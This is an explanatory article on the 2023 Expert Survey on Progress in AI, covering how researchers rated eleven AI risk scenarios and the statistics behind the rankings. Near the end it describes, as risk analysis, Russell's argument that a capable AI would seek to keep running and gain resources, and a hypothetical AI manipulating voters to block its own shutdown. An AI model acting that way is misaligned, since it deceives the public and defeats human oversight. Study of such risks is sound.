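# How AI researchers rated AI risk scenarios in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

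## The survey and its eleven scenarios

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which researchers who publish on artificial intelligence (AI) forecast how fast AI will advance and how it will affect society. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. About half of them rated how much concern each of eleven harmful AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The scenarios included deepfakes, engineered viruses, mass automation and AI systems with the wrong goals. The spread of false information drew the widest concern. The scenarios about wrong goals drew less, even though the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more.

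### Organisers, publication and funding

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led all four editions of the survey. Her co-authors on the 2023 edition came from AI Impacts, the psychology department of the University of Bonn and the computer science department at Oxford, and one was an independent researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* first appeared as a preprint in January 2024 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and reported the 2023 results with some comparisons to earlier years. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys together and adds two co-authors from the 2022 survey. The scenario results are the same in both versions. The opinions in the 2025 version are two years older than its publication date. Respondents gave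 them within a year of ChatGPT's release, and a few months after two widely signed open letters had warned of the dangers of AI.

In the journal version, Grace and colleagues credit two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund; the preprint credited only Open Philanthropy. Both funders make grants for work on risks from advanced AI, so readers may fairly wonder whether the survey leans toward findings they would welcome. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents, to keep the sample from skewing. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of slanting results for money, but it doesn't address the milder worry that people who already think a good deal about advanced AI chose and worded the questions. Readers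 have to judge that from the questionnaire, which the team has published in full along with anonymised data. The team also preregistered the survey and its analysis, and the ethics committee of the University of Bonn approved the project.

### Who received the survey

The team aimed to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Two are conferences that cover artificial intelligence as a whole, AAAI and IJCAI. Three are conferences that focus on machine learning, which builds systems that learn from data. These are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The sixth venue is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Earlier editions covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at those two conferences and had 738 respondents.

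Publication is a transparent test of expertise because nobody on the team had to decide who counts as an expert. But it selects for expertise in developing and studying AI methods, and several of the scenarios depend on things outside that work, such as how authoritarian states govern or how hard it is to make a virus. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape where AI leads.

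The team gathered about 21,800 names from the publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's results page, describes how the team then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. The team shuffled the addresses into random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 for taking part and offered the next 1,003 nothing. It invited both pilot groups on 11 October 2023. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the $50 offer to everybody, including the unpaid pilot group. Depending on the country, respondents could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to charity.

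Everyone else received an invitation on 15 October and up to four reminders, and the survey closed on 24 October. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The team received responses from 2,778 of these, a rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Of those who did begin answering, 95% reached the end, and the team puts their median time at 16 minutes.

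### How 1,345 people came to rate the scenarios

The team had more questions than anyone would answer in 15 minutes, so each respondent saw only some of them. According to AI Impacts, respondents received one of several questions or blocks at each stage of the survey, chosen at random and independently of the other stages. The one exception was the format of questions about dates, which stayed the same for each respondent throughout. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year.

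Most questions therefore went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. The scenarios went to about half, and 1,345 people rated them. Most of the other respondents were never shown the scenarios. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because the raters were selected at random, they represent all 2,778 respondents, with some loss of precision. For a percentage near 50, a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way at the 95% level. That margin reflects only random selection and doesn't account for the 85% of researchers with working addresses who never responded.

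Among other questions, the raters, like all respondents, estimated when AI would be able to do four narrow tasks from a pool of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. They also estimated when machines would outperform people across the board. Some answered a version of this question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others answered one about the automation of all occupations. The survey defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

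Every respondent then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts, this was the first mention of extinction in the survey, and respondents who rated the scenarios did so before reaching it. The survey ended with one of three differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

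That last draw matters for any comparison between the ratings and the extinction estimates. The question about extinction from any AI cause had 1,321 answers, the version about extinction through loss of human control had 661, and the version limited to the next hundred years had 655. If the scenario raters were split in the same proportions, about 670 of them answered the any-cause version, about 340 the loss-of-control version and about 330 the hundred-year version. So roughly three in four scenario raters gave no probability for extinction through loss of control, and about half of the people who did give one never rated the scenarios. The published ratings and medians come from random samples of the same population that only partly overlap.

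### The question and its items

Respondents judged how much concern each scenario deserves in the next thirty years, that is, up to about 2053. For each one they chose among four levels: no concern, a little concern, substantial concern and extreme concern. The eleven scenarios, in the survey's words or very close to them and arranged by subject, were:

- AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends.
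- AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes.
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population.
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses).
- AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals.
- Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, for example when a system learns to discriminate by gender or race in hiring.
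- Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless.
- Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives.
- People interact less with other humans because they spend more of their time interacting with AI systems.
- A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe.
- AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful, and humans play a smaller role in making decisions.

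The catastrophe scenario also came with an example of what the system might do, but the label in the published chart is cut off after "develops and uses powerful".

Respondents could answer "I don't understand" to any scenario. Between 2 and 22 people did so, depending on the scenario, and Grace and colleagues left those answers out of the percentages. Even 22 answers are under 2% of the raters, too few to change a result much. Respondents could also write in and rate an "other" scenario, which 115 people did, about one in twelve. The eleven scenarios were evidently clear to nearly everyone, and few respondents felt a need to add another, though some who had other worries probably left them out because writing in a scenario takes more effort than ticking a box.

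Before running the survey, the team tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, who explained aloud how they understood each question. Grace and colleagues list questions on "diverse potential risks" among the 2023 additions. Their journal article reports scenario ratings only for that year, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

Three terms from the wider discussion of AI risk help in reading the list. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a dangerous group uses it to engineer a virus. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as in the last two scenarios on the list. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes economies and institutions, without a malicious user or a misaligned system. For example, automation could leave most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues do not sort their scenarios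 under these headings, and not every scenario fits neatly under one.

None of the eleven scenarios mentions HLMI, so respondents had to decide for themselves how capable AI would be over the next thirty years, and two researchers could have rated the same automation scenario with very different AI in mind. Their forecasts of AI's capabilities varied widely. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, within the thirty years. For the automation of all occupations, which seems to be nearly the same event, the pooled forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and cannot explain it.

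### Where the ranking comes from

The researchers rated each scenario separately, so they could answer "extreme concern" or "no concern" for all eleven. They did not have to compare scenarios, such as deepfakes and engineered viruses, or divide a fixed amount of concern among them. No respondent produced a ranking, though reports of the survey often present the scenarios as one, with false information at the top.

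The order of the scenarios comes from adding up the answers, which can be done in more than one way. A scenario's concern share is the percentage of raters who chose either "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and its extreme share is the percentage who chose "extreme". Grace and colleagues use the concern share to name the leading scenarios in their text but arrange their chart by extreme share, and the two orders differ. For example, the scenario of dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, ties for third place in the text and comes fifth in the chart.

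## How the researchers rated each scenario

Of the 1,345 researchers who rated the scenarios, 86% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Authoritarian control and dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, tied at 73%, and worsening inequality had 71%. The two scenarios about misaligned AI had lower shares, but each scenario concerned at least a third of the researchers, according to AI Impacts' announcement of the results.

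### The results

For six of the eleven scenarios, Grace and colleagues report the share of researchers who were concerned. Five of these figures appear in their account of the ratings. The sixth appears only later, in a comparison with opinion polls. It concerns near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless, which 47% found an "important concern". They don't define that phrase, but it most naturally means "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

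Grace and colleagues' chart has a bar for each scenario, split into the four levels of concern but without figures. The text doesn't give the share of researchers who chose extreme concern for each scenario, but the bars are ordered by that share, and the table uses the same order. The margins in the table are 95% sampling margins, calculated further below, and a dash means that they print no figure.

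| Place by extreme share | Scenario | Concern share | Margin (points) | Place by concern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% | ±1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | 79% | ±2.2 | 2 |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | ±2.4 | 3 (tie) |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality | 71% | ±2.4 | 5 |
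| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% | ±2.4 | 3 (tie) |
| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | – | – | 6 to 11 |
| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | – | – | 6 to 11 |
| 8 | People interact less with other humans | – | – | 6 to 11 |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | ±2.7 | 7 to 11 |
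| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | – | – | 6 to 11 |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | – | – | 6 to 11 |

The five missing shares all lie between a third and 71%. The lower limit comes from AI Impacts' announcement. The upper limit follows from the text, where Grace and colleagues list the five scenarios with the highest concern shares, ending with inequality at 71%.

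### Whether the misaligned-AI catastrophe passed one half

For five scenarios, well over 50% of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. In the abstract of their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that more than half of respondents thought this about "six different" scenarios. The preprint's discussion says "over half of eleven", which also means at least six. They never name the sixth. The abstract of the journal version gives no number and lists misinformation, authoritarian control, inequality and "other scenarios".

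The sixth scenario above half must be one of the five without a printed figure, because the scenario about automation and economic power is at 47%. Those five include the bias scenario and the catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals are not set right. If exactly six scenarios passed half, only one of the five did, so the bias and catastrophe scenarios cannot both have passed.

Bias is more likely than the catastrophe to have passed one half, because it had the higher extreme share. The catastrophe could have passed one half instead if enough extra raters gave it "substantial" concern to make up for its smaller number of "extreme" answers. Engineered viruses overtook inequality in this way, ranking fifth by extreme share but ending with a concern share two points higher than inequality's. The other three candidates had even lower extreme shares than the catastrophe, so they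 would have needed even more "substantial" answers to get ahead of bias.

Another survey question about the same worry presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of the 1,322 respondents who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. This result isn't directly comparable with the scenario ratings, because the question asked about the importance of a research problem, had five possible answers and set no thirty-year limit.

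The published figures don't show whether more than half of the researchers found the misaligned-AI catastrophe seriously concerning, though the share was probably below half. Finding out would require counting the answers in the anonymised data. The other scenario about wrong goals, in which humans play a smaller role in decisions, is less likely to have passed half, since it ranked tenth by the share of researchers who rated it an extreme concern.

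The average rater chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for an estimated six to seven of the eleven scenarios. The six printed shares add up to 429%, or 4.3 scenarios per rater. Of the other five shares, one lies between 50% and 71% and four lie between a third and 50%, so together they add between 1.8 and 2.7 scenarios. A low place in the table mostly means that fewer raters marked that scenario in addition to the several that nearly everyone marked.

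### How the order changes with the cut-off

The same five scenarios rank highest by both measures, with false information first and manipulation of public opinion second. By extreme share, authoritarian control is third, inequality fourth and engineered viruses fifth. By concern share, authoritarian control and engineered viruses tie for third, and inequality is fifth.

The order changes because of the "substantial" answers. Authoritarian control and engineered viruses have the same concern share, to the nearest point. Since authoritarian control had more "extreme" answers, engineered viruses must have had more "substantial" ones. Inequality also had more "extreme" answers than engineered viruses, but its concern share was two points lower, so on the rounded figures its "substantial" share must be more than two points smaller. Neither order is the correct one, because the extreme share counts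 only the most worried people, while the concern share counts extreme and substantial worry equally.

The choice affects what readers take away. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, an article on a news site about AI, highlights disinformation, mass manipulation and population control by authoritarian rulers, the top three risks in the chart. It does not list engineered viruses among the specific risks, although the share of researchers concerned about them was about as large as for authoritarian control. The article also says researchers worry less about disruption of the labour market. The two automation scenarios rank ninth and eleventh in the chart, but they describe near-full automation with severe effects on most people. The survey did not ask researchers to rate ordinary job losses.

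A mean score would use all four levels of concern. Suppose "no concern" scores 0, "a little" 1, "substantial" 2 and "extreme" 3. The mean for a scenario is then the sum of three shares, written as decimals:

mean score = share with at least a little concern + concern share + extreme share

A person who answers "extreme" counts in all three shares and adds 3, a person who answers "substantial" counts in the first two and adds 2, and so on. Readers can therefore work out part of the order without the full data. If one scenario has a higher figure than another for all three shares, it must also have a higher mean, and it would still rank higher under any other scoring that gives more points for more concern.

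False information leads on both of the shares that can be compared. Its mean would be lower than that of manipulation of public opinion only if its "no concern" share were more than seven points higher. Only 14% of raters gave false information less than substantial concern, so more than half of that 14% would have to have chosen "no concern" over "a little", while far fewer raters did so for manipulation. False information's first place is therefore about as certain as it can be without the full figures. Manipulation is also ahead of authoritarian control on both shares, by six points on one of them. The order of authoritarian control, inequality and engineered viruses is less certain. Authoritarian control is ahead of inequality on both shares and probably has the higher mean, but inequality and engineered viruses each lead the other on one share, so either could have the higher mean.

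The scoring also treats the step from "a little" to "substantial" concern as equal to the step from "substantial" to "extreme", although the question included no instruction to treat the levels that way. Giving more points for "extreme" would raise the score for inequality relative to the score for engineered viruses, and giving fewer would lower it.

### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

A different random selection of raters would have given slightly different percentages. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

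margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For engineered viruses, with a share of 73% and 1,345 raters, the square root is 0.0121. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, so the range is 70.6% to 75.4%. The margin shrinks as a share moves away from 50%, which is why it is only 1.9 points for false information. The formula assumes that the raters are a small sample from a very large group. If we only want to estimate what all 2,778 respondents would have answered, the margin for 73% falls to about 1.7 points, because nearly half of them answered.

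The range for false information is 84.1% to 87.9%, and the range for manipulation of public opinion is 76.8% to 81.2%. These ranges do not overlap, and the two results differ by seven points, or about 94 people. The ranges for engineered viruses (73%) and inequality (71%) mostly overlap, and the results differ by two points, or about 27 people. If two separate groups of 1,345 people had given these answers, the margin of error on the difference between them would be 3.4 points, which is larger than the two-point difference.

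Comparing ranges this way is only a rough check, because the same people rated both scenarios. The gap between the totals comes entirely from people who are concerned about one scenario but not the other, since anyone concerned about both adds one to each total. A proper test, such as McNemar's test for paired answers, compares the number of people concerned only about the first scenario with the number concerned only about the second. The fewer people there are in these two groups, the more precisely the survey measures the gap.

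Grace and colleagues do not publish how the ratings overlap, but at least 65% of raters must have been concerned about both false information and manipulation of public opinion, since 86% were concerned about the first and 79% about the second. If the overlap was that small, the margin of error on the seven-point gap between them would be 3.1 points. If everyone concerned about manipulation was also concerned about false information, it would be 1.4 points. The gap is larger than the margin in either case. So is the six-point gap between manipulation and the two scenarios at 73%, where the margin cannot exceed 3.7 points.

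The same reasoning doesn't establish a clear gap between engineered viruses and inequality. The margin of error on that gap could be anything from 0.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how many raters were concerned about both. A two-point difference would be clear only if fewer than about 14% of raters were concerned about exactly one of the two scenarios. If the two ratings were unrelated, that share would be about 40%. People who worry about one AI scenario probably tend to worry about others, which would lower the share, but engineered viruses and inequality are quite different subjects, and it would fall to 14% only if raters answered the two questions very similarly. The printed 73% and 71% are also rounded, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from one to three points.

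False information had the highest share of concerned researchers, followed by manipulation of public opinion. The next three scenarios were too close to rank. Economic powerlessness was far behind them, with a range of 44.3% to 49.7%.

### Excluded answers and the scenarios respondents added

The 2 to 22 "I don't understand" answers excluded from each scenario matter only for close comparisons. If a scenario with a concern share of 73% had 22 such answers, counting them as unconcerned would lower the share to 71.8%. A change of that size could not move false information or manipulation of public opinion out of the top two places, but it is more than half the gap between engineered viruses and inequality, which is another reason to treat those two as tied.

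Of the 115 people who wrote in a scenario, 75% gave it substantial or extreme concern. Ranking "other" third on this basis, between manipulation of public opinion and the two scenarios at 73%, would be misleading. All the raters judged the listed scenarios, including ones they had never worried about, whereas people who write in a scenario have usually thought of it because it worries them. The 75% amounts to about 86 people, or 6% of the raters, and with only 115 responses the margin of error is about 8 points. Perhaps more surprisingly, the other 29 or so gave little or no concern to the scenario they had added. The paper does not list what anyone wrote, so it is unclear whether these respondents had a common worry that the eleven scenarios missed.

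## What a rating of concern does and does not measure

Researchers may have rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely, because they thought it would be disastrous, or both. Grace and colleagues note this ambiguity and say that their results cannot resolve it. Each rater weighed likelihood and severity in whatever way seemed natural, so the 86% for false information is not an estimate of how probable or how harmful deepfakes are.

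A rating of concern can reflect how likely a rater thinks a scenario is or how severe it would be. This ambiguity matters most when comparing a common harm with a rare but much larger one. People were already using AI to make deepfakes in 2023, so a rater could be almost certain that AI would spread false information. No misaligned AI had ever caused a catastrophe, but such a catastrophe would be far worse than most deepfakes. Raters who thought mainly about likelihood would rank the two scenarios in the opposite order from raters who thought mainly about severity.

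### Concern as a question about attention

Asking how much concern a scenario "deserves" can also mean asking where attention would be useful, a reading that Grace and colleagues do not mention. Some raters may have found an AI catastrophe both plausible and terrible but thought that nobody could do much about it in 2023, before the dangerous systems existed. They could reasonably have answered "a little concern", and rated deepfakes higher because platforms and governments could act on them at once.

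Elsewhere in the survey, respondents did distinguish between how important a problem is and how valuable it is to work on. Although 54% called the problem in Stuart Russell's argument at least very important, AI Impacts reports more divided answers on how valuable it was to work on it "today, compared to other problems in AI". Of those who answered, 31% said it was more or much more valuable, 39% as valuable, and 30% less or much less valuable. Part of the difference comes from the comparison, since a very important problem may be no more worthwhile to work on than other problems. But many respondents evidently didn't take "important" to mean "work on this first". Most respondents (57%) also thought the problem was harder than others in AI. That could be a reason not to work on it now, if progress seems out of reach, or a reason to start early, if a hard problem needs more time.

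Raters may also have compared the concern a scenario deserves with the concern it already gets. Of 671 respondents, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who thinks this might rate a scenario low to counter public alarm. But 70% of the 1,329 respondents who answered a question about AI safety research wanted society to give it more priority, and people who think a danger is neglected might rate it higher for that reason.

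Respondents probably based their ratings on how much attention a scenario deserves less often than on how likely or how bad it is. A description of a bad event tends to make people think about its likelihood and severity before they think about what anyone should do. Still, the data don't show which ratings were based on attention.

### Two scenarios and three ways to rate them

A simplified example shows how much the choice of reading can matter. Suppose that scenario A has a 90% chance of causing 10 units of harm and scenario B has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units. The expected harm of each is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm:

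A: 0.90 × 10 = 9 units

B: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units

All the raters in this example accept these figures, but they differ in what they base their ratings on.

| Basis of the rating | Scenario A | Scenario B | Ranks higher | Possible answer for A | Possible answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 90% | 1% | A | Extreme concern | No concern |
| Severity | 10 units | 10,000 units | B | A little concern | Extreme concern |
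| Expected harm | 9 units | 100 units | B | Substantial concern | Extreme concern |

The answers in the last two columns are only examples, because the survey didn't state how likely or harmful a scenario had to be for each level of concern. Raters who judge by likelihood and raters who judge by severity give scenario B answers at opposite ends of the scale, even though they agree on every fact about it.

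Suppose that 70 of 100 raters judge by expected harm and 30 by likelihood, and that they answer as in the table. All 100 give A substantial or extreme concern, but only 70 do so for B. A therefore leads by 30 points in concern share, even though 70% of the raters think B has eleven times the expected harm of A. B leads in extreme share, 70% to 30%. So a scenario can lead in concern share because nearly everyone finds it fairly serious, even if most people find another one worse.

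Rating by expected harm depends heavily on small probabilities, which few people can reliably tell apart. B has the greater expected harm only if its chance of happening is above 0.09%, because 0.0009 × 10,000 is 9 units, the same as for A. A rater who lowered the estimate for B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000 would reduce its expected harm to 5 units and put A first.

For the same reason, asking researchers for probabilities would not fully solve the problem. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think the effect might be smaller in their own survey because AI researchers have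 quantitative training, but they don't rule it out. A four-level scale at least doesn't imply more precision than respondents have.

### The top of the scale

The scale had no level above "extreme concern", so a rater who thinks that deepfakes deserve extreme concern and that human extinction would be a thousand times worse can only give both the same answer. Each scenario gets 3 points under the 0 to 3 scoring described earlier. The bottom of the scale has a similar limit, since "no concern" can mean that a scenario is impossible or that it has a one-in-a-million chance.

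This ceiling cannot explain why misaligned AI ranked below false information, because it can only produce ties. People who are more concerned about an AI catastrophe than about false information may have to rate the two equally, but they never have to rate the catastrophe lower. False information had a concern share of 86%, and the share for the misaligned-AI catastrophe was at most 71%. At least 15% of the raters, or about 200 people, therefore gave false information substantial or extreme concern and gave the catastrophe only a little or none.

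The "extreme" answers support the same conclusion. False information had the highest share of extreme ratings and the catastrophe had the seventh highest, so many people who called false information an extreme concern chose a lower level for the catastrophe, although they could have rated it higher. They may have thought it too unlikely, too distant, or not worth much attention yet.

The ratings show how many researchers reached a given level of concern about a scenario, but not how strongly the most worried felt, because "extreme" was the highest option. A researcher who expected misaligned AI to kill everyone and one who expected AI to make unfair hiring worse count the same if both chose "extreme". The extinction questions did not have this limit because respondents could enter any probability, and a minority entered figures far above the median.

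### What the thirty-year window left out

AI could already spread false information in 2023, so that scenario could cause harm throughout the thirty-year period, up to about 2053. Scenarios that required much more capable AI could cause harm only during the part of the period that remained after such AI arrived.

The ratings of concern covered a period ending in 2053. The survey's pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, six years before that period ends. For full automation of labour, it gave a 10% chance of feasibility by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so the chance by 2053 was between 10% and 50%.

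The two automation scenarios also require employers to adopt the technology, and most people to then lose their economic power or struggle to find meaning. Neither scenario can be more likely than the automation itself. A rater who expected automation to come late could therefore think mass powerlessness would be terrible and still give it little concern for this period. However, the scenarios involve only "near-full" automation, which could come well before the last occupation is automated.

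The HLMI date also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away, in 2057. The first date is thirteen years before the end of the window, and the second is after it. So it isn't possible to say with any confidence whether the typical rater expected HLMI to exist during most of the window's last decade or at no point in the window.

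Both scenarios about wrong goals involve a powerful AI system. If raters took this to mean a system far beyond human ability, they may have expected it later than HLMI. Elsewhere in the survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, thirty years later would be 2077. A researcher could therefore, without contradiction, expect misaligned AI to become a grave danger this century and rate it as little concern before 2053. The extinction questions covered the next hundred years or had no time limit.

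There are two reasons not to put too much weight on the thirty-year window. First, a catastrophe may not require HLMI. A system still worse than people at many tasks could do great damage if its operators gave it control of weapons or a power grid, and the scenarios don't specify how capable the system is. Second, "in the next thirty years" can refer to when the concern is deserved rather than when the disaster happens. If preparing for a disaster takes decades, one that people expect in 2070 may deserve a great deal of concern now. Raters who understood the question this way had no reason to give later dangers lower ratings.

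The survey's anonymised data would allow a partial test of whether the window lowered the ratings for misaligned AI. If it did, raters who expected HLMI early should have rated those scenarios higher than raters who expected it late, while both groups should have rated false information about the same. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast, so roughly 830 of the 1,345 raters should have one. Comparing only the ratings for misaligned AI would give weaker evidence, because people who expect rapid progress may worry more about AI in general.

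The forecasts have also moved since 2023. AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results. The 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. A thirty-year window starting at the end of 2024 would include about twelve years after the HLMI date, twice as many as in 2023, but full automation would still fall far outside it.

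### Asking about likelihood and impact separately

A single question about concern forces respondents to combine their judgements of likelihood and impact, so a middling answer can mean either "unlikely but terrible" or "fairly likely and fairly bad". Grace and colleagues could not separate these judgements. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which AI experts and registered voters in the United States judged both the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks, ranging from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation.

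Asking about likelihood and impact separately also helps in comparing groups. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more impactful than the experts did. If the survey had asked only about concern, voters would probably have seemed more worried, but readers couldn't have told whether they thought the risks were more likely, more harmful, or both. Voters also favoured slower AI development, and both groups preferred international oversight of AI to national or corporate governance.

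The difference between voters and experts was in the same direction for likelihood and severity. It doesn't show whether the two had opposing effects on the ESPAI ratings, because that depends on how the same people compared different scenarios.

Asking about likelihood and impact separately still leaves a ceiling if the impact scale has a maximum. Suppose respondents rate the impact of scenarios A and B from 0 to 100. A rater gives B, with its 10,000 units of harm, a score of 100. A proportional score for A would be 0.1, but a rater who thinks of A as a moderate harm might well give it 20. Multiplying likelihood by impact then gives 18 for A and 1 for B, although B's true expected harm is about eleven times A's. Separate ratings can show whether scenarios rank differently by likelihood and by impact, but multiplying the two scores doesn't reliably rank them by expected harm.

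The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined likelihood and severity in one answer. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* uses the answers to plot each risk by its expected severity and its likelihood of causing significant harm. The experts also named their top three concerns, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists the leading risks by severity and by concern. Competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks but not among the five leading concerns.

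## Which scenarios are misuse and which are misaligned AI

Grace and colleagues did not classify their scenarios by the source of the risk, so anyone who reports that researchers worried more about misuse than about misaligned AI is relying on their own classification. Two scenarios clearly describe misuse and two clearly describe misaligned AI, and both misuse scenarios drew wider concern than either misaligned AI scenario. But the two scenarios that drew the widest concern, false information and manipulation of public opinion, don't fit neatly into either category.

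### Who or what intends the harm

In misuse, a person or group intends the harm. With misaligned AI, no person intends the harm, but a system pursues the wrong goal. Structural harms are unintended side effects of AI that does roughly what people want. Other harms are better called accidents, because a system does its job badly.

People can intend a harm without thinking of it as harm. A ruler who uses AI to watch the population may believe he is keeping order, but he still intends to control people, and that control is what makes the scenario bad. By contrast, a company that automates its warehouses intends to cut costs, and if its former workers lose their economic power, that is a side effect.

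The table shows the result of this test for all eleven scenarios. A scenario is a clear case if the result is the same for every likely way it could happen.

| Scenario | Who or what intends the harm | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian rulers control their population | The rulers | Misuse |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools | The groups | Misuse |
| Wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe | No person; a system pursues the wrong goal | Misaligned AI |
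| Systems with wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | No person; the systems pursue the wrong goals | Misaligned AI |
| Economic inequality worsens | Nobody | Structural |
| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | Nobody | Structural |
| Automation makes people struggle to find meaning | Nobody | Structural |
| People interact less with other humans | Nobody | Structural |
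| AI systems manipulate public opinion | A propagandist, nobody, or the system itself | Unclear |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | A deceiver, or nobody | Unclear |
| Biased systems make unjust situations worse | Usually nobody | Accident |

In the two misuse scenarios, the people responsible are named as "authoritarian rulers" and "dangerous groups", whereas the descriptions of the two misaligned AI scenarios specify the AI's wrong goals. The questionnaire included an argument by Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts reproduces, for how such goals could arise without anyone wanting harm. Russell argues that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values because the objective does not limit them. For example, a system with the sole objective of raising crop yields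 might drain a river to irrigate the fields because its developers, who cared about the river, left it out of the objective.

Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. This leads towards the scenario in which systems with the wrong goals become very powerful. It is a case of misaligned AI because it specifies wrong goals. If people instead voluntarily handed more and more decisions to AI that works well, the risk would be structural.

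In the inequality scenario, AI disproportionately benefits "certain individuals". They may well want that benefit, but the scenario doesn't require them to want other people to fall behind. Inequality could worsen even if no employer deliberately used AI to exploit workers, though some might.

### Manipulation of public opinion

"AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends" could describe at least three different events:

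- A government runs thousands of fake accounts, written by AI, to win support for a war. This is misuse.
- A social media company trains a recommendation system to keep people on its site. Angry posts hold their attention, so the system shows more of them and opinions harden, although nobody at the company wanted that. This is structural if the system is doing what the company asked. It is closer to misaligned AI if what matters is that public opinion was one of the variables that the company left out of the objective.
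- An AI system shifts public opinion to protect a goal of its own, for example by turning voters against a law that would shut it down. This is misaligned AI.

In the manipulation scenario, AI systems are the subject of the verb "manipulate", whereas in the authoritarian scenario the rulers "use" AI. This is only weak evidence that the manipulation scenario describes misaligned AI, because "AI systems worsen economic inequality" has the same subject and hardly anyone would take it to mean that the systems want inequality. "Manipulate" does imply a purpose, but in everyday speech that purpose could easily belong to whoever runs the system.

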